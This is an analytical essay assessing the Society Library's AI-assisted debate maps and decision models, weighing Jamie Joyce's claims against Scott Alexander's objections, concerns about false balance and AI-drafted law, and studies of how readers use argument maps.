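Joyce argues that big public questions have become too complex for the people who have to answer them. She told The Jim Rutt Show that finding every point of view on an issue might take someone 10,000 hours. Even then, she writes in her essay, nobody could hold a thousand linked claims in mind at once, so people need to write arguments down for the same reason that engineers draw schematics. A chatbot saves them this work, but it tends to give one answer and hide the dispute behind it. A map shows the answers people have given and leaves a record that others can audit. AI now makes such maps affordable, which could help citizens and officials consider more views before they decide.

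The first step is sound for research. But reading the Diablo Canyon map at one item a minute would take 98 hours, and a map ten times larger would take about half a year of full-time work. Joyce answers that readers can filter out what they don't need. A reader who filters the map down to the position she already holds, however, may finish with better arguments for it and no broader view of the debate.

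Joyce's 2022 comparison with chatbots is dated, since current models will list rival positions, with links, if asked. Her narrower point is that people have to steer a chatbot through a subject they don't yet know, and she expects even this to change. A map still has the advantage of being a fixed, shared reference. Two council members who ask a chatbot about the old dam may get different lists, but with a map they can open the same node and discuss where they disagree about it.

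The audit trail helps only if somebody follows it, and AI has reduced the work of building a map much more than the work of checking one.

### Decision models and computed laws

The most developed use is the decision model for city councils. In the interview excerpted in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library*, Joyce complains that officials weigh things in the "black box of their own minds", where nobody can spot a bias or a mistake in logic. The model records that reasoning through small votes, and its results separate the idea itself from the plan for carrying it out. The arguments can come from internal memos, recorded interviews, newspaper coverage and emails, according to FWD50's *More logical decisions in local gov* (2021), the notice for a conference talk by Joyce.

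Adding up small votes can produce a result that depends on how the mapmaker divides the arguments. Suppose the model for the dam lists three arguments for removal (cost, salmon and flood liability) and three for repair (irrigation, boating and history). A council member agrees with all six, so the tally is tied. The mapmaker then splits the salmon argument into the return of the fish, the income from anglers and the benefit to other wildlife. She now favours removal by five to three, though her views haven't changed and she has learned nothing new. Reporting the results by topic would reduce this effect. Letting her weight each argument would too, but the reasoning behind her weights would remain hidden.

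Voting on small pieces may also change people's answers. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), researchers asked participants whether they supported a policy, both before and after judging its individual clauses. Support rose every time. The researchers treated this as basic evidence that people had deliberated, and perhaps the participants understood the policy better. They may also have found it awkward to reject the whole policy after approving most of its parts, in which case a decision model could push a council towards approving a proposal.

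Joyce will also turn a map into a report, a draft law or an educational chatbot, and Deep Tech Week lists policy writing among the organisation's services. A two-page brief for a council member has room for perhaps ten arguments, so its writer has to choose which to include, a choice the map was supposed to avoid. Unlike an ordinary brief, though, it can link each sentence to the relevant node in the map, where the council member can see the objections.

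AI Politician is the most ambitious of these projects and the hardest to assess. *Society Library AI Policy*, a directory entry from Civic Tech Field Guide, gives the project's slogan, "Computationally constructed legislation", but doesn't explain how it works. The name is older than today's language models. It appears in the Society Library's profile on Handshake, a student jobs site, next to reviews from people who interned at the organisation in 2019. There, the organisation promised to "reinvent (without replacing)" the legislative process through a two-chamber system that would resist corruption and the tyranny of the majority.

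Joyce's plan for "computable policy" is probably the best clue to what the slogan means now. Software would weigh the arguments in a map, using probabilities or some other method, and look for proposals that have strong evidence and avoid legislating on irreconcilable values. For the dam, it might recommend lowering the water level for ten years, because both camps could accept that. But someone would have to decide how the software should weigh a farmer's lost water against an angler's lost fish, which is most of what the town is arguing about.

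Drafting laws with AI carries another risk. *AI-Generated Law*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, warns of "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. An earlier essay on the blog, *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, explains how AI could help a lobbyist produce them. One tool would propose changes too small to attract attention, another would estimate what each was worth to a company, and a third would work out whom to lobby. Legislators may not know that AI was involved. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters before its sponsor disclosed that ChatGPT had written it.

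A debate map could offer some protection if every clause of a draft had to link to the arguments for it. An exemption for dams under 41 feet would stand out if the map had no argument for that number. But a lobbyist could publish a respectable-looking argument for 41 feet, and software that collects arguments from everywhere would include it.

### The users Joyce names

In her essay, Joyce says that a mediator called in the Society Library to help cities make ballot decisions, that a senator and a think tank asked which policy they should pass, and that OpenAI's policy team asked for maps. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked her to present the organisation's methods. University libraries have asked about using its mapmaking software, and more than thirty university students have learned the method.

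There is little outside confirmation, though the Internet Archive, which she also names, has published plenty about her work there. For the cities, the FWD50 notice describes a divided council that used a decision model, but doesn't name the council or give the outcome. Civic Tech Field Guide's *city level decision making tool* (2024) adds that users can get toolkits as well as custom models, and quotes an unattributed description of the effect as "mindset shattering". OpenAI, xAI, the senator and the think tank don't appear to have commented publicly.

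None of this makes her account unlikely, since an AI company deciding how its models should handle disputed questions has an obvious reason to want a list of positions. But Joyce doesn't claim that anyone who asked for a map changed a policy because of it, and she doesn't say which of these people received AI-built maps.

### Scott Alexander's objections

Alexander gets many grant applications from people who want to improve debate with software, and he turns them all down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, he starts with the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, concluding that lockdowns were bad also requires the size of the harm and of the benefits, a specific lockdown to assess, and some theory of what is good. Someone who objects to lockdowns on civil rights grounds may think the whole calculation misses the point. A diagram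 with a few circles leaves all this out, and adding enough circles to include it makes the diagram too unwieldy to help.

Joyce, who has counted about 168 such projects, agrees with him about most of them. She replies that the long list of further questions *is* the map. This answers the charge of oversimplifying well but the charge of unwieldiness poorly, because she also says that the Diablo Canyon map is too large to show on a screen all at once. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they would like a language model's reasoning drawn as a graph, and one suggested something much smaller, with three or four layers of three to five nodes each, or 20 nodes at most.

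Alexander's next objection is that disputes rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy. He recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The panel's closest answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument that AI will improve itself explosively, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually have. A map could not mark either position as an error.

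Joyce concedes this almost entirely. She accepts that people often disagree about frames rather than facts, that the crux is usually how to weigh different kinds of evidence, and that no map will move someone who doesn't want to change. She says these points count only against using maps to settle fights. But they matter for her own uses too, because a council that agrees on every fact about the dam still has to decide whether salmon matter more than irrigation. A map can at least help the members see that this is what they disagree about. One reader who replied to Astral Codex Ten wanted a tool to do this by showing whether two people disagree about how bad an outcome would be or about how likely it is.

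His remaining practical objection is that hardly anyone wants such a tool. He says people online enjoy taking potshots, and an app for careful argument would need many willing opponents to be useful. Joyce calls this his strongest argument and answers that her users are people who aren't part of the dispute, such as an official who has to vote or a student who hasn't made up her mind. She compares the map to a trial record, which is meant for the judge and jury more than for the lawyers. Her reply is convincing because a reference work doesn't need to match two users at the same time.

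It also narrows her claim a good deal. Later in the essay she writes that people will do this kind of work only when forced to, as schools force students to do homework, and that perhaps few people care about sincere inquiry. If so, the maps could help public deliberation mainly through officials, teachers and other intermediaries. Her comparison with Wikipedia is less helpful here, because Wikipedia became popular by giving people a short article to read.

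### False balance and the wording of claims

Critics on Twitter also complained that the Society Library gave harmful or baseless ideas undue weight by placing them beside better ones. The organisation had promised "equal inquiry" into all points of view, and it changed the wording to "equal scrutiny". Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show that the maps don't present ideas as equal, because readers see each one with its objections, evidence and labels.

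That works best for claims that somebody has answered. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, warns that people may treat an unrefuted argument as a winning one. An obscure theory about the dam might have no objections beneath it only because no engineer has heard of it. Its node would look less disputed than the node for a mainstream estimate that dozens of people have attacked.

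Context also doesn't tell a reader how many informed people hold each view. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (Hahn, Madsen and Reed, 2022) proposes that researchers build an argument map together, that a wide sample of their field evaluate it and answer a poll, and that policymakers receive both. Policymakers could then read a lone dissenter's reasons and see from the poll that the dissenter was alone. The pilot tested only the mapmaking. The Society Library could add such polls to its factual questions without declaring anything true or false. Polling experts on value questions, however, would credit them with authority they don't have.

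Whoever words and sorts the claims can influence readers even if every node is accurate. Joyce has seen how hard neutral wording is. She said on The Jim Rutt Show that she once tried to remove biased words from a Wikipedia page on a subject that was suddenly in the news, but another editor kept restoring them within seconds until she got a warning. She thought the other editor was acting in good faith, so presumably both believed they were defending the neutral version.

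She concluded that a few editors with spare time shouldn't decide what counts as fact. But Deep Tech Week names only three people at the Society Library, and a map has far more wording to settle than an encyclopedia page. Using a language model to choose the wording doesn't solve the problem. If the model uses "dam removal" instead of "river restoration", it may do so in thousands of nodes, and readers may mistake the consistency for neutrality. The organisation publishes its policies on such matters as documents that anyone can comment on. This is useful, but an outsider would have to notice the pattern before complaining about it.

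### Who gets the practice

The think tank DemocracyNext raises a worry that would apply even to a perfect map. Its paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen people meet to weigh evidence and make recommendations, are valuable partly because they exercise abilities that weaken without use. The paper lists seven of these abilities, including reasoning, self-reflection and dialogue, and for each distinguishes AI that strengthens it from AI that replaces it.

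Chwalisz and colleagues' views support some features of debate maps and count against others. They approve of AI that turns dense briefing material into other formats, which resembles the different wordings and videos in a Society Library node. They also approve of visualisations that let a group explore its own arguments. But they object to AI that identifies gaps in knowledge by itself or weighs competing views for people. The labels for missing evidence could identify gaps in this way if nobody reviewed them, and computable policy would clearly weigh views for people. In the paper, they hypothesise about these effects but do not measure them.

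The Society Library's own testimonials illustrate this worry. Joyce says students told her the method gave them a "new sight". A climate research intern from 2019 wrote in a Handshake review that they realised they had never fully examined where their opinions came from. The organisation hopes for these effects, but they happened to people who learned to *make* maps. If software makes the maps instead, the people who read them may get much less out of them.

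### Evidence from readers

Wang and colleagues ran the closest test of reading an AI-built map. They gave 204 people 15 puzzles each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a language model's reasoning as either a small argument map or organised text with the same content, and could then change their answer. The model argued for a wrong answer on five of the puzzles.

On hard verbal puzzles, people who saw the map were about 20 percentage points less likely to follow the wrong reasoning and about 18 points more likely to correct their errors. On easy verbal puzzles, the map made no reliable difference. On visual puzzles, it lowered the rate of correction by 23 points. Yet participants found the map less satisfying for the verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfying for the visual ones. The benefit also seemed to come mostly from people who enjoy hard thinking, and the map made them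 somewhat more likely to reject correct reasoning too.

This supports Joyce's claim that a visible structure helps people audit an argument. It also suggests that she shouldn't judge her maps by whether readers like them. But the puzzles had right answers and the maps were small, and Wang and colleagues note that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicting values. It is still unclear whether a similar map would help someone decide about a dam.

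Most evidence on polarisation comes from people talking to each other. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites studies in which participants in deliberative forums learned facts about policy and became less hostile to the other side. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations with language models against earlier deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 on the researchers' scale in the polls, but did not shrink in the chatbot conversations, where the change of +0.03 could easily be chance. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The result fits Joyce's doubts about chatbots, but if conversation between people is what reduces the gap, reading a map alone may not reduce it either.

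Maps might help more when a group discusses them. At a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation run by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, participants started from a diagram of the statements that had most divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that opinions shifted and polarisation fell, though the amounts varied by statement. The diagram showed who disagreed about what but not their arguments, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the discussion. Asking the public to build the map has gone less well. *Reason Against the Machine* describes platforms where people needed a lot of help from moderators to enter their ideas and took their ordinary conversations elsewhere. The Society Library avoids that problem by building the maps for them.

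Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show in 2022 that she was very interested in measuring whether reading opposing views in a map leaves people less polarised and less aggravated than arguing with an opponent. She does not appear to have published such a measurement. You Are Not So Smart lists a "Town Hall Experiment" among its links on the Society Library, but neither results from it nor any follow-up with the divided city council seem to be public.

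A first trial needn't be expensive. Wang and colleagues paid each participant at most $8.50, so paying another 204 people would cost less than $2,000. A third of them could read part of a map, a third the same material as plain text, and the rest could question a chatbot. Each participant would then name the positions people hold and give the best argument for one they personally reject.
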